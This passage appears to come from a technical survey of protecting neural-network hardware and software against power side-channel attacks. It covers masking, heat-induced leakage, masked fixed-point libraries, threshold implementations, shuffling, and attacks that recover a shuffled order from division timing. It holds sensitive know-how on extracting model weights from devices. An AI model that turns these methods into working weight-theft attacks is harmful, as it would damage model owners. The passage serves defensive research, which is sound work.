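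This is hiding rather than masking, because it uses no random numbers. The remainder modulo 1,024 is the lowest ten bits of the ordinary product. An attacker who knows the input can calculate the other remainders for each candidate weight just as easily, so the failures at 150,000 traces may only mean that those channels give a weaker signal. In any case, the attacker can choose the easiest point, where the protection only doubles the work. The moduli are also fixed, and drawing them at random for each inference would at least make the remainders harder to predict.

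Morshedzadeh and colleagues also report that the protected version passed a t-test with 20,000 traces. That is too few to show much, since their own CPA succeeded with twice as many. Including the reverse converter, the protection increased the number of LUTs by 53% and flip-flops by 34%, without reducing accuracy. They describe earlier modular designs as protecting only isolated operations, but ModuloNET masks the computations of a whole network, while their own experiment covers one layer.

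### When the shares affect each other

Masking with two shares relies on a mathematical assumption and also on a physical one, that the power the chip uses for one share does not depend on the other. The total power is then the sum of two separate contributions, and its average does not depend on the secret value.

The one-bit example used earlier, in which the chip draws one unit of power for each share that equals 1, shows what happens if this fails. Suppose that the shares influence each other slightly, so that the chip draws an extra amount c when both are 1:

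P = s₀ + s₁ + c·s₀s₁

If the secret is 0, the shares are both 0 or both 1, and the average power is 1 + c/2. If the secret is 1, exactly one share is 1 and the average is still 1. The averages differ by c/2, which is enough for a first-order attack. With c = 0.02, the difference is a hundredth of what an unmasked bit would produce, so the attack takes about 10,000 times as many traces.

Parts of a chip that share a power supply can affect each other even when no logic connects them. When one part draws more current, the supply voltage dips slightly and changes the power that other parts use. A glitch-extended probe doesn't capture this effect because it reads only the values that feed into a wire, so ModuloNET's proofs don't cover it. Dubey and colleagues knew that masked circuits on FPGAs could start to leak at a high temperature, voltage or clock speed, but placed attacks that exploit this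 outside the scope of their work.

### Heating the chip through its own inputs

Earlier experiments had produced this kind of leak in masked circuits by heating them in a climate chamber to between 50 and 70 °C. In 2024 Mehta and colleagues tried to heat a masked neural network using only its inputs. They targeted the repaired copy of ModuloNET, which had 100 inputs and 64 neurons in each hidden layer and ran on an Artix-7 FPGA at 10 MHz.

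Memory uses power whenever its bits flip. The attacker keeps sending images made of alternating 0s and 1s, so that many bits in the input memory change at every clock cycle. The chip reached 72.9 °C with these images, compared with 42.1 °C with normal ones, and the temperature levelled off after about 20 minutes. This is within the chip's permitted range, so an overheating alarm would not stop the attack. The evaluation board had no temperature sensor, so the team took these readings on another board with the same type of FPGA.

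Mehta and colleagues attribute the leak to timing. Heat changes how fast transistors switch, which changes the glitches in a circuit and the way its parts disturb each other. When they raised the temperature from 25 to 61.5 °C, the delay of a flip-flop fell by about 1% and that of a chain of ten LUTs by 9%. At 73.6 °C, both delays were longer than at room temperature. These measurements confirm that heat affects timing, but they don't show how the change in timing makes the shares interact, and the team leaves the theory to future work.

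The experiment also didn't heat the chip the way a real attacker would. A leakage test needs its own fixed and random images, so the team couldn't overwrite the input memory during measurements. Instead, they added 120 small memory blocks to the chip and flipped the bits in those. They argue that this understates the danger, because a larger network would have more input memory to heat. But a single 784-pixel image, stored as two 15-bit shares per pixel, needs only 23,520 bits, which fits into one full-size block. Their copy of ModuloNET reserved far more input memory than that. The attack therefore threatens accelerators that hold a lot of input data on the chip, such as video processors, more than a small digit recogniser like the original ModuloNET. It also requires a user who can keep writing to that memory at close to full speed.

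### What the attacks recovered

The cool chip had passed the t-test, but the heated chip exceeded the threshold at some points in a test with 2 million traces. Mehta and colleagues then tried CPA on a hidden layer and the output layer.

| Masking | Temperature | Attack | Hidden layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Normal | First-order | 230,000 traces | 70,000 traces |
| On | Normal | First-order | Failed with 1 million | Failed with 500,000 |
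| On | Normal | Second-order | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| On | Heated by memory | First-order | 880,000 | 200,000 |
| On | Climate chamber | First-order | 70,000 | 110,000 |

The attack on the heated chip distinguished the correct guess for the weights from 14 wrong ones in both layers, which goes further than detecting leakage. But the team didn't go on to extract even one whole layer. The attack on the output layer also assumes that the attacker can predict that layer's inputs, which requires knowing the weights of all earlier layers.

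Heating wasn't necessary on this board, because a second-order attack on the cool chip needed 200,000 traces, no more than the memory-heated attack needed on either layer. By the rule given earlier, heating would become useful once the noise was a little over twice as strong, because the first-order attack on the heated hidden layer would then need fewer traces than the second-order attack. Noise that strong is a serious possibility, since many real devices are noisier than an evaluation board.

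The climate chamber results are harder to explain, because the attack on the masked hidden layer needed fewer traces there than the attack on the unmasked layer at normal temperature. A slight interaction between shares should produce a much weaker signal than no masking at all. Mehta and colleagues say the random number generator seemed to work normally throughout. They report no attack on the unmasked version in the same chamber, which would have shown whether heat strengthens the signal in general. Until someone repeats the experiment, the exact trace counts deserve less confidence than the finding that a masked network that passes its tests when cool can still leak when hot.

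Heating a chip from the inside matters most for remote attacks. Some cloud providers reject customers' designs that contain circuits commonly used to generate heat, but writing images to memory is normal behaviour. Mehta and colleagues didn't carry out a remote attack, which would also require a way to measure power from a distance, with a sensor that stays accurate as the chip warms up. For an attacker who has the device in hand, the method mainly saves money, since the researchers' climate chamber cost more than $10,000.

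They discuss several remedies but test none of them. A designer could divide the input memory into blocks that use less power, or keep the inputs in a separate memory chip, which would slow the network down. Neither would help against an attacker with a climate chamber. A third share might help, because in the simple model above any two of three shares are random, so an interaction between two no longer reveals the secret. The attacker would then need an interaction among all three shares or a second-order attack, but the design would need a third adder and larger masked gates. A simpler first step is to run the leakage tests on a hot chip as well as a cool one.

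## Masking multi-bit weights in software and on chips

ModuloNET can mask a weighted sum with two ordinary adders because every weight is −1 or +1. But many networks for small devices use weights of 8 bits or more. Masking these networks involves multiplications, a rescaling step after each sum, and activation functions that output more than a sign.

### What changes with more bits

A chip without floating-point hardware usually stores fractions in fixed-point form, as whole numbers with an agreed number of fractional bits. With four fractional bits, it stores 1.5 as 24 and 2.25 as 36. Their product is 864, which has eight fractional bits, so the chip shifts it four places to the right to get 54, or 3.375 in the original format. Without this step, called truncation, the numbers would grow longer at every layer. A BNN can skip truncation because multiplying by −1 or +1 adds no fractional bits.

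Splitting both the inputs and the weights into two shares turns each multiplication into four, and using three shares turns it into nine. *Double Strike* (2026) describes this quadratic growth as the trade-off for masking's provable security.

ReLU also becomes harder to compute. It passes positive totals on unchanged, so the chip has to find the sign and multiply it by the total, all in shares. Smoother activation functions, such as the sigmoid and GELU, involve exponentials, which small devices often approximate with polynomials or ratios of polynomials. On shares, the multiplications would require further truncations, and a ratio would also need a masked division.

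*A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) describes versions of ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GELU and Swish that all take 108 clock cycles on a Cortex-M4, whatever the input. By "masking", the paper seems to mean selecting a result with bit masks, not splitting it into random shares. The method hides the function's running time, but the processor still handles the real values.

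### A masked library in C

Athanasiou and colleagues wrote a C library that splits every input, weight, bias and intermediate result into two 32-bit arithmetic shares. In the earlier 8-bit example, the library would multiply an input of 5 (shares 200 and 61) by a weight of 3 (shares 100 and 159) as follows. It first draws a random number, say 77, and starts one running sum at 77 and the other at −77, which is 179 modulo 256. It then adds the products 32 and 227 to the first sum, giving 80, and 56 and 212 to the second, giving 191. The two sums add up to 271, which wraps to 15. One random number is enough for a whole neuron, however many inputs it has.

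For ReLU, the program converts the neuron's total to Boolean shares, takes the top bit and inverts it. It then converts this bit to arithmetic shares and multiplies it by the total. This takes 36 multiplications and 130 bitwise operations per neuron, which is little compared with the 3,136 multiplications in the weighted sum of a neuron with 784 inputs. Max-pooling finds the larger of two values from the sign of their difference.

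Gadgets that are secure individually can fail when combined in the last step of ReLU, which multiplies a number derived from x by x itself. Suppose a program doubles x by doubling each share, then multiplies the result by x. One of the partial products is 2x₀x₁, which involves both shares of x. If x is 1, one of the two shares is always even, so this product is always a multiple of 4. If x is 0, the product is not a multiple of 4 half the time, so an attacker with a single probe can tell the two cases apart.

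Athanasiou and colleagues prevent this with gadgets that provably satisfy a stricter condition, 1-strong non-interference (1-SNI). Each output share on its own must be random and independent of the gadget's input shares. In the doubling example, the program would subtract a fresh random number from one share and add it to the other. A gadget that then combines the result with x can no longer bring the two shares of x together. Because every gadget in the library meets this condition, the proof extends to whole networks, unlike any of the proofs for ModuloNET. But it covers only ordinary probes, not glitches.

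The measurements cover much less than the proof. They used a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, running on a Cortex-M4 at 168 MHz. With constants in place of the random numbers, the network leaked strongly in 100,000 traces. With random numbers, a first-order test found no leakage in a million traces, while a second-order test found the leakage expected of any two-share design. A separate computer generated the shares and random numbers, so the tests did not cover the weight refreshing that a real device would do itself.

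### Saving random numbers

Random numbers were the largest overhead. A layer with 784 inputs and 128 neurons needs about 101,500 of them per inference, nearly all to refresh the weights. Athanasiou and colleagues reduced this to nine by using one random number for all the weights in a layer and reusing the others across its neurons. They proved that an attacker with a single probe still learns nothing.

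The table gives the slowdown on a desktop processor, compared with unmasked fixed-point code. All the networks classify MNIST digits.

| Network | Unmasked cycles | Slowdown, separate random numbers | Slowdown, reused random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 15 neurons | 106,000 | 33.5 | 5.6 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 7.0 million | 31.7 | 5.5 |
| Small convolutional network | 6.2 million | 8.0 | 3.4 |
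| Larger convolutional network | 58.8 million | 4.1 | 2.4 |

The slowdown of "about 2–5" reported in the abstract by Athanasiou and colleagues therefore applies only to the version that reuses random numbers. Convolutional networks slow down less, partly because they have fewer weights to refresh. The library also doubles the memory needed for the network's numbers, which matters on a microcontroller. The team had to cut the input to 250 values to run the 15-neuron network on the Cortex-M4, where the slowdown was about the same as on the desktop.

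### Leaks inside the processor

A proof about an algorithm assumes that each intermediate value is probed separately. A processor, however, keeps these values in a few registers that it constantly overwrites, and its power draw depends on how many bits flip. In an earlier example, 200 and 199 were the Boolean shares of 15. If one overwrites the other in a register, four bits flip, as they would for any other pair of shares of 15. The power trace then leaks the Hamming weight of the secret, as it would without masking.

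Arithmetic shares leak less directly. When one share of x overwrites the other, the lowest bit flips exactly when x is odd, and the higher bits depend on x in more complicated ways.

A programmer can keep the two shares in different registers, but a processor also has registers that programs cannot access directly. Its pipeline works on several instructions at once and holds their operands in these registers between stages. If one instruction multiplies the first share of an input and the next multiplies the second, the second share may overwrite the first in such a register. Memory buses cause the same problem. The library's multiplication routine uses the two shares of each input in consecutive products, so whether it leaks depends on the processor and on how the compiler arranges the code.

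The compiler can also undo the protection by changing the order of additions. In the example above, the program has to add 56 to the masked running sum before it adds 212. A compiler may instead add 56 and 212 to each other first, since the final result is the same. But that partial sum contains no fresh random number, and its distribution depends on the real input and weight.

Josep Balasch and colleagues showed in 2014 that overwriting one value with another can, in theory, weaken masking. A program that resists attacks of order d when only single values leak is guaranteed to resist only order d/2, rounded down, when transitions between values leak too. With two shares, the guaranteed order is zero. Athanasiou and colleagues treated transition leakage as a separate question. Their test detected no leakage, which is evidence that the compiled program for the tiny network had no strong transition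 leak on that board, but a different compiler or processor could give a different result.

Reusing one random number for a whole layer makes overwriting more dangerous. If two neighbouring weights are equal, their masked shares are equal too, so no bits flip when one replaces the other. If the weights differ, the average number of flips depends on the difference between them. An attacker who averages many traces could look for this signal, which TVLA would not detect. With a separate random number for each weight, the flips would be random. Reuse also helps a second-order attacker, because if the program loads the same random number for each of 784 products, averaging those readings within a single trace reduces their noise by a factor of 28.

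The usual remedy is to write the sensitive routines by hand in assembly language for one processor. Gérard and Guerreau (2025) did this in *High-Order and Cortex-M4 First-Order Implementations of Masked FrodoKEM* for an encryption scheme that, like a neural network, spends much of its time multiplying matrices. They adapted the code to stop leaks caused by the processor's internal structure and checked the first-order gadgets with TVLA. A network library would need similar work for every type of processor it supports.

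### When truncation goes wrong

Masked fixed-point arithmetic can also give wrong answers. Athanasiou and colleagues truncate the two shares separately, using a method that Payman Mohassel and Yupeng Zhang developed for computations split between several parties. The program shifts the first share to the right, then negates the second share, shifts it, and negates it again.

Suppose the shares are 8 bits long and the program has to drop four bits from x = 40. The exact answer is 2.5, so either 2 or 3 is acceptable. The result depends on the random shares:

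| First share | Second share | First share truncated | Second share truncated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 236 | 60 | 14 | 244 | 2 |
| 96 | 200 | 6 | 253 | 3 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 242 | **−13** |

The shares add up to 296 and wrap round to 40 in the first two rows, but add up to 40 without wrapping in the last row. Negating the second share turns the addition into a subtraction, 20 − 236 = −216. This equals 40 modulo 256, but dividing −216 by 16 gives −13.5 instead of 2.5. Of the 256 equally likely values of the second share, 40 cause this error.

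For k-bit shares, the probability of failure is |x|/2ᵏ, so longer shares make failure rarer. The library uses 32-bit shares and six fractional bits. A neuron total of 10 has twelve fractional bits before truncation, so x = 10 × 2¹² = 40,960 and the chance of failure is about one in 105,000. For values up to the limit the team chose, the chance of success is at least 99.997%, but a misprint in the paper gives the rounded value of this figure as the chance of a wrong result.

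A failure shifts the neuron's total by about a million. If the correct total was positive, it becomes a large negative number and ReLU sets it to zero, which may do little harm. But if the correct total was negative, a value near a million enters the next layer and can outweigh all the other inputs.

Masking changed the test networks' accuracy by −0.33 to +0.19 percentage points. Athanasiou and colleagues saw no pattern across architectures, but the largest loss was in the larger convolutional network. Judging by its layer sizes, that network truncates about 19,000 sums per image, so even a very rare error has many chances to occur. Ordinary rounding errors could also explain the loss.

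When Shin and colleagues built their masked BNN in software, they removed the gadgets that reduced accuracy. In their published test program, masking changed no hidden or output value for any of 10,000 MNIST images. The masked network misclassified 1,097 of them, as the unmasked version would have.

A network with multi-bit weights can't leave out truncation. Exact truncation requires determining, without combining the shares, whether their sum wrapped around, and then correcting the result. This check needs a masked carry, much like the one ModuloNET computes to find a neuron's sign.

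### A fixed-point accelerator

Brosch, Probst, Glaser and Sigl moved masked fixed-point arithmetic from software to an FPGA in 2024. They changed an existing arithmetic masking scheme for feed-forward networks to prevent incorrect results, and showed that the individual hardware modules are secure against glitch-extended probes. A t-test on the FPGA showed no leakage of secret information in 2 million measurements.

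The accelerator ran up to 38 times as fast as the masked software it was compared with, which mostly shows the advantage of dedicated hardware over a processor. It also had about 4.1 times the throughput of other masked hardware accelerators, though several earlier designs, including BoMaNet and ModuloNET, handled only binary weights.

An arithmetic design like this one must convert shares whenever it needs a sign, and the converters can be slow or leak, as Mehta and colleagues found in their copy of ModuloNET. *Efficient Boolean-to-Arithmetic Mask Conversion in Hardware* presents a first-order converter that takes one clock cycle and a second-order one that takes four, regardless of the number's length. Both come with formal proofs that account for glitches and with leakage tests on an FPGA. Such converters could speed up the return from the sign bit to arithmetic shares after ReLU, but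 they do not perform the arithmetic-to-Boolean conversion that the chip needs to find the sign.

### Three shares and threshold implementations

Trichina's gate and domain-oriented masking use registers to keep glitches from combining shares. A threshold implementation, which Svetla Nikova and colleagues introduced in 2006, instead arranges the computation so that no part of the circuit receives all the shares of any secret. This rule is called non-completeness. For a masked AND it requires three shares:

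p₁ = a₂b₂ ⊕ a₂b₃ ⊕ a₃b₂

p₂ = a₃b₃ ⊕ a₃b₁ ⊕ a₁b₃

p₃ = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁

The nine products add up to ab. The circuit for p₁ never receives a₁ or b₁, so a glitch-extended probe on p₁ reads only two of the three shares of each secret. Any two shares are random, so the circuit can't reveal a or b, no matter how late its signals arrive or how often its gates switch.

The output shares must also be evenly distributed, or they will be poor masks for the next gate. The formulas above don't distribute them evenly. If a and b are both 0, each of the four possible combinations of output shares should occur a quarter of the time, but all three shares are 0 in seven cases out of sixteen. The designer corrects this with a fresh random bit. The designer also needs a register between successive gates, because otherwise glitches could carry the missing shares forward.

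In *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures*, Maji, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) used this method in a chip with multi-bit weights. The chip runs at up to 125 MHz and occupies 0.159 mm² in a 28 nm manufacturing process. Users can configure it for fully connected networks or for one-dimensional convolutional networks, which suit signals such as heart recordings.

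The chip masks both the weights and the inputs, because inputs such as a health monitor's readings can be as private as the model. It stores the weights encrypted with the Trivium cipher, and a decryption unit that is also protected against power analysis prepares them for the masked computation. This addresses a weakness of MaskedNet, which did not split its weights into shares. The chip splits each input into shares at the start and combines the shares of the result only to output the winning class.

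All the arithmetic uses Boolean shares. Multiplication and addition take a lot of work because the chip has to build them from masked ANDs, but the sign of a total is available without conversion. ReLU takes one masked AND per bit.

*Attacking & Defending Embedded Neural Network Implementations against Power Side-Channel Attacks* (Maji, 2022) reports leakage tests of the multiply-accumulate operation. The unprotected version exceeded the TVLA threshold after about 1,200 traces, while the protected version stayed below it for 2 million. Threshold implementation, the masking method used, formally rules out first-order leakage, even with glitches, as long as each part of the circuit follows the method's rules.

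| | Unprotected | Protected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per multiply-accumulate | 2.1 pJ | 11.5 pJ | 5.5 |
| Latency for 50 multiply-accumulates | – | – | 1.4 |
| Chip area, including memory | – | – | 1.64 |

The area figure looks low for a three-share design partly because it includes memory, which takes up space in the unprotected version too. Maji's comparison lists a 101-fold latency for BoMaNet, but that figure is for a single neuron; the whole network slows by 3%.

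### The largest masked networks

Every masked network described so far is small. MaskedNet has the most weights, about 2.9 million, but each is a single bit and the chip doesn't split them into shares. The largest network that Athanasiou and colleagues ran with multi-bit weights in shares has about 794,000 weights. Their larger convolutional network has only about 29,000 but reuses them so often that it needs more than three times as many multiplications. Both networks classify handwritten digits. Athanasiou and colleagues left recurrent networks and harder datasets to future work.

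*Protected hardware processing device* (Mayer and Mendel, 2026), a patent application from the chip maker Infineon, describes a neural-network accelerator whose multiply-accumulate units take two shares of each operand and a random number. A switch returns the units to normal operation for work that needs no protection, as in the RISC-V co-design by Dubey and colleagues. The application is not evidence that Infineon has built or tested such a chip.

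As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a masked transformer, the type of network behind large language models, or a masked network that runs on a GPU. Mohammadi and colleagues list threats to transformers as an open research direction, but attacks have already begun. *Energon* (2025) reports using a GPU's power and temperature readings to identify a language transformer's family with 95% accuracy and a vision transformer's with 91%. The attack recovers the architecture but not the weights.

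Transformers would be hard to mask even on custom hardware. Besides GELU or a similar function, they usually contain a softmax, which needs exponentials and division, and normalisation steps, which need square roots. They also multiply activations by each other, and the shortcut of splitting only the inputs and leaving the weights whole would not work for those products. The gadgets of Athanasiou and colleagues could handle the products, but they include none for exponentials, division or square roots.

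Many commercial accelerators rule out masking because the operations they support are too limited. The Google Edge TPU, a small chip for running networks on devices, accepts only a fixed set of operations on 8-bit numbers and has no conditional instructions. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) point out in *No TPU Left Behind* that existing countermeasures would need changes to the hardware, the firmware or the compiler.

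An alternative is to train several versions of each layer's weights, which work in any combination, and choose among them at random for each inference. To choose the second of three versions, the chip multiplies them by 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results. For convolutions, whose weights must be constant, it computes the convolution with every version in random order and keeps one output. Leakage fell below the TVLA threshold for most of a network, and accuracy changed by less than 1%.

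Each version in their method is a complete set of working weights, and the average power signal stays the same, so the method is not masking. By their analysis, protection grows with the square of the number of versions, while model size and running time grow linearly. An attacker with enough traces could still search for one version of each layer, which would be enough for a working copy of the network.

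## Shuffling the order of operations

Shuffling is a form of hiding in which the chip performs a network's usual multiplications and additions in a new random order at each inference. The chip may process the first weight at a given moment in one run and the ninth weight at that same moment in the next. Because CPA compares the same moment across many traces, it then mixes readings from different operations.

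### What the chip can reorder

A network's layers have to run in sequence, because each layer needs the outputs of the one before. Within a layer, the chip can compute the neurons in any order, since no neuron depends on the others. It can also compute and add up a neuron's products in any order, as Batina and colleagues proposed. If a designer shuffles both orders, any multiplication in a layer of 10 neurons with 15 inputs each can happen at any of 150 moments.

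Parallel hardware leaves less to shuffle, because neurons computed at the same time have no order to change. They also usually share the same input value, so they can't each process their inputs in a different order. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends shuffling for small accelerators that perform fewer than 15 calculations at a time. Larger ones get some protection from the noise of their own parallel operations.

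Designers commonly choose the order in one of two ways. A full random permutation makes every order equally likely, so 16 operations have 16!, or about 21 trillion, possible orders. A random starting index keeps the usual sequence but begins at a random point and wraps round at the end, so 16 operations have only 16 possible orders. With this method, four neurons might run in the order 3, 4, 1, 2, but never 3, 1, 4, 2.

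### How many more traces an attack needs

Suppose that the operation an attacker wants to observe is equally likely to fall at any of n moments, and the attacker looks at just one of them. In one trace out of n, the reading comes from the right operation and follows the attacker's prediction. In the rest, it comes from another operation and, in the simplest case, has nothing to do with the prediction. The covariance between prediction and reading is therefore n times smaller than without shuffling. The readings vary about as much as before, so the correlation falls by the same factor:

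ρ_shuffled = ρ / n

Since the number of traces grows with 1/ρ², the attack needs n² times as many.

An attacker can do better by adding up the readings from all n moments in each trace. The sum always includes the right operation, whatever the order, so the covariance returns to its original value. However, the sum also contains n − 1 unrelated readings. If all the readings are independent and vary equally, the standard deviation of the sum is √n times that of one reading:

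ρ_summed = ρ / √n

The attack now needs only n times as many traces. *Higher-Order Masking and Shuffling for Software Implementations of Block Ciphers* (Rivain, Prouff and Doget, 2009) gives a short proof. The table applies both rules to an attack that needs 200 traces without shuffling.

| | n = 16 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra factor, one moment | 256 | 1,048,576 |
| Traces, one moment | 51,200 | 210 million |
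| Extra factor, all moments summed | 16 | 1,024 |
| Traces, all moments summed | 3,200 | 204,800 |

Summing requires the attacker to record every moment at which the operation might occur and to know where those moments are.

When the chip shuffles the multiplications in a neuron, the attacker can also reduce the unrelated variation by keeping all the inputs constant except one. The other products are then the same in every run, and so is their total contribution to the sum, as long as the chip leaks in the same way at each moment. Only measurement noise still accumulates. If V is the variance caused by the target product and σ² is the noise variance at each moment, the number of traces grows by a factor of

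(V + nσ²) / (V + σ²)

With n = 16 and V equal to σ², this is 8.5 instead of 16.

The rules apply less exactly to shuffled neurons, because all of them use the same inputs. A reading from the wrong neuron still depends on the known input, but through a different weight. The attacker may see peaks for several neurons' weights and have to work out which weights belong to the same neuron. They don't have to recover the neurons' original order, because swapping two hidden neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output.

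### Shuffled networks in software

Nozaki and Yoshikawa (2021) shuffled the order of the multiplications within each neuron of a network running in software. Brosch, Probst and Sigl (2022), in *Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling*, also shuffled the order of the neurons and tested the result with real measurements on a microcontroller. They concluded that a commonly used network protected this way could no longer feasibly be attacked in a reasonable time.

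The best-known figure from that work is a theoretical estimate of about 47 million traces for a network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons, reported in *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025). The estimate is consistent with the n² rule. There are 15 × 10 = 150 multiplications between the first two layers, and 150² is 22,500, so 47 million traces would correspond to about 2,100 without shuffling. If the estimate rests on that rule, an attacker who summed all 150 moments would need about 313,000 traces. Collecting that many is still a substantial effort, but many of the laboratory tests described earlier used more traces.

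Brosch and colleagues also added a defence against attackers who set all inputs but one to zero. Zeroing those inputs would make the attack much easier, because their products would all be zero and the one product that changes would stand out.

### A random start on a masked chip

Dubey and colleagues added shuffling to the Kogge-Stone version of their Boolean-masked BNN. At each layer, the chip starts with a random neuron, continues to the last one, and then returns to the first. This takes 16 more LUTs and 10 more flip-flops, because the chip only has to start reading its memory at a random address.

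They chose a random start because a full permutation is awkward to generate in hardware. Each step needs a random number from a different range, but random number generators normally produce ranges whose sizes are powers of 2. Taking a remainder to fit the range makes some orders slightly more likely than others. Discarding out-of-range numbers avoids that bias but makes the running time vary. For a similar reason, the team didn't shuffle the 784 inputs within a neuron.

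The masking already protects against first-order attacks, so shuffling here is meant to hinder second-order ones. Dubey and colleagues claim that with 1,024 possible starting points, an attack needs about a million (1,024²) times as many traces. The claim holds only for an attacker who studies one moment. The chip processes both shares of a value together, so the attacker can square the reading at each moment, as in an ordinary second-order attack, and add up the 1,024 squares. By the summing rule, the attack then needs only about a thousand times as many traces.

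The paper's introduction reports second-order security up to at least 3 million traces, but the detailed results for the shuffled version cover only first-order tests. Even the unshuffled ripple-carry design had passed a second-order test with a million traces because the signal was weak. Passing with 3 million traces therefore doesn't show how much the shuffling contributed.

The team also converted 2 million traces to the frequency domain, which discards most timing information and so could undo the effect of shuffling. They found no first-order leakage. Masking alone should produce that result, so this test doesn't measure the benefit of shuffling either.

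### When the starting point leaks

Both rules above assume that the attacker knows nothing about the order. But the chip consumes power when it handles the order, for example when it fetches a weight from a shuffled address, so the power trace may reveal information about the order.

Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues (2012), in *Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks*, studied shuffling on an 8-bit microcontroller running the AES cipher, which has 16 operations to shuffle. They built a profile of the chip's leakage, including what it leaked about the order. With this profile, the shuffled cipher was as easy to attack as an unprotected one when only the starting point was random. Each of the 16 steps leaks a noisy clue about the same starting point, and an attacker can easily test all 16 possibilities against the combined clues. A full permutation was harder to attack because an attacker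 can't test 21 trillion orders for every trace.

They also found that the order leaked when the chip handled the key itself. The registers holding different parts of the key used slightly different amounts of power, and this helped identify which part the chip was using. An implementation could therefore leak its order even if it had prepared that order without leaking anything.

For a layer of 1,024 neurons, a random starting point is only a ten-bit secret, and the chip steps through more than a thousand addresses that all depend on it. An attacker who could read the starting point from each trace would remove the whole benefit of shuffling, leaving only the masking. Nobody has reported such an attack on the BNN, but the possibility makes even a thousandfold gain uncertain. With a full permutation of 1,024 neurons, the number of possible orders has 2,640 digits, so the attacker would have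 to recover the order piece by piece.

### Why designers combine masking with shuffling

Masking amplifies the effect of noise but does little without it. Shuffling makes existing noise more effective, because the attacker has to combine measurements from many moments, only one of which contains the signal, and so collects noise from all of them.

Rivain and colleagues combined shuffling with any number of shares to protect AES. They noted that advanced attacks had already broken earlier schemes that combined shuffling with only two shares. In the part of the cipher that is hardest to mask, their scheme moves all the shares of a value together. An attacker can then combine the shares at each moment as usual and sum the results over the moments, so shuffling n values makes the attack harder by only a factor of n.

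*Bitslice Masking and Improved Shuffling* (Azouaoui, Bronchain and colleagues, 2022) improved the combination of masking and shuffling by giving each set of shares its own random order. If the first shares of 16 values run in one order and the second shares in another, an attacker doesn't know which readings belong together. For each value, only one of the 16 × 16 = 256 possible pairs is right. The table gives the extra factor for 16 values when noise is high and the order doesn't leak.

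| Method | Two shares | Three shares |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of a value move together | 16 | 16 |
| Separate order for each set of shares | 256 | 4,096 |
| One order for all shares of all values | 496 | 17,296 |

The last method offers the most protection, but Azouaoui and colleagues found that separate orders gave the best return for the cost.

This could restore the millionfold gain in some masked networks. For example, MaskedNet runs its adder tree once for each share, so it could process its 1,024 neurons in a different order each time. But the activation function, the weakest part of that design, wouldn't benefit because it has to bring both shares of a neuron together.

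When processor time is limited, Azouaoui and colleagues recommend masking first and shuffling whatever is left. For example, a program that has to perform 128 masked AND operations on a 32-bit processor should pack 32 operations into each instruction, which makes masking efficient, and then shuffle the four groups. Shuffling is most useful when random numbers are slow to generate and there are many independent operations, as there are in a neural network. Neither method is secure without a minimum level of physical noise.

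In *A side-channel attack on a masked and shuffled software implementation of Saber*, Ngo, Dubrova and Johansson (2023) also broke an encryption scheme protected by both first-order masking and shuffling in practice. They trained neural networks on the device's leakage and recovered the secret key with 6,168 (24 × 257) different measurements, each repeated a number of times that depended on the implementation.

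### How division revealed the order

Software usually generates a full permutation with the Fisher-Yates algorithm. The program starts with a list of N numbers and works backwards from the last position, which programmers call position N − 1 because they count from 0. At each position i, it draws a random number r, computes

j = r mod (i + 1)

and swaps the entries at positions i and j. The table follows the algorithm for four inputs.

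| i | Random r | j | List after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 mod 4 = 2 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 mod 3 = 1 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 mod 2 = 0 | 4, 1, 2, 3 |

The neuron now starts with its fourth input. The order is secret only as long as the values of j are.

*BLACKJACK* (Ganesan, Fishkin et al., 2023) recovered those values from the remainder calculation. The chip it used, an ARM Cortex-M0+, has no division circuit, so it divides in software by repeated shifting and subtraction, much like long division on paper. The two numbers determine how many steps the division takes and whether each step subtracts. Dividing 100 by 8 takes as many clock cycles as dividing it by 15, but the power traces differ.

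The attacker knows the divisor because it counts down from N to 2 and N is visible in the trace. They measure how long the division took, then pass the trace to a small classifier trained for that combination of divisor and duration. In the experiments by Ganesan and colleagues, the classifiers identified r with 100% accuracy from a single trace. One trace is enough because a division takes many cycles, while the multiplication in an ordinary attack takes one.

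The attacker can then calculate every j, repeat the swaps, and rearrange the pieces of each trace into their original order. Ordinary CPA then works as if the chip had not shuffled anything. Ganesan and colleagues conclude that software shuffling gives no additional security, although they don't report how many traces the complete attack takes. They also tested only one type of processor. The Cortex-M4 that Brosch and colleagues used has its own division instruction, which is much faster, so an attacker there would have fewer samples.

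A later conference poster by Wu, Wu and colleagues, *Cracking the AI Nut*, again proposes a shuffling defence for neural networks based on Fisher-Yates.

### BlackJack

Ganesan and colleagues designed a small circuit, BlackJack, that produces a random order without division. It splits the operations into bins and gives each bin a counter. For ten operations and two bins, the counters start at 0 and 5. At each step, the circuit picks a bin at random, outputs its counter and adds 1 to it. One possible order is 5, 0, 1, 6, 2, 7, 8, 3, 9, 4. If the chosen bin has no operations left, the circuit moves to another that does. The number of bins is a power of 2, so the circuit can use random bits directly to pick a bin.

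The full design has 16 bins per loop and can shuffle up to four nested loops, such as the rows, columns and channels of a convolution. The processor fetches the next index with a new instruction that takes one cycle, and the circuit prepares the following index while the processor multiplies. In a 65 nm design, BlackJack and its random number generator add 2.46% to the chip's area and 3.28% to its power consumption.

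Simulations of seven models gave the following increases in running time:

| Model | Software shuffling | BlackJack |
|---|---|---|
| Digit recogniser, fully connected | 76% | 1.15% |
| Digit recogniser, convolutional | 40% | 0.19% |
| Activity recogniser, convolutional | 271% | 0.21% |
| Average of all seven | 101% | 0.56% |

According to Ganesan and colleagues, Brosch and colleagues reported only 18% for software shuffling because their network was so small.

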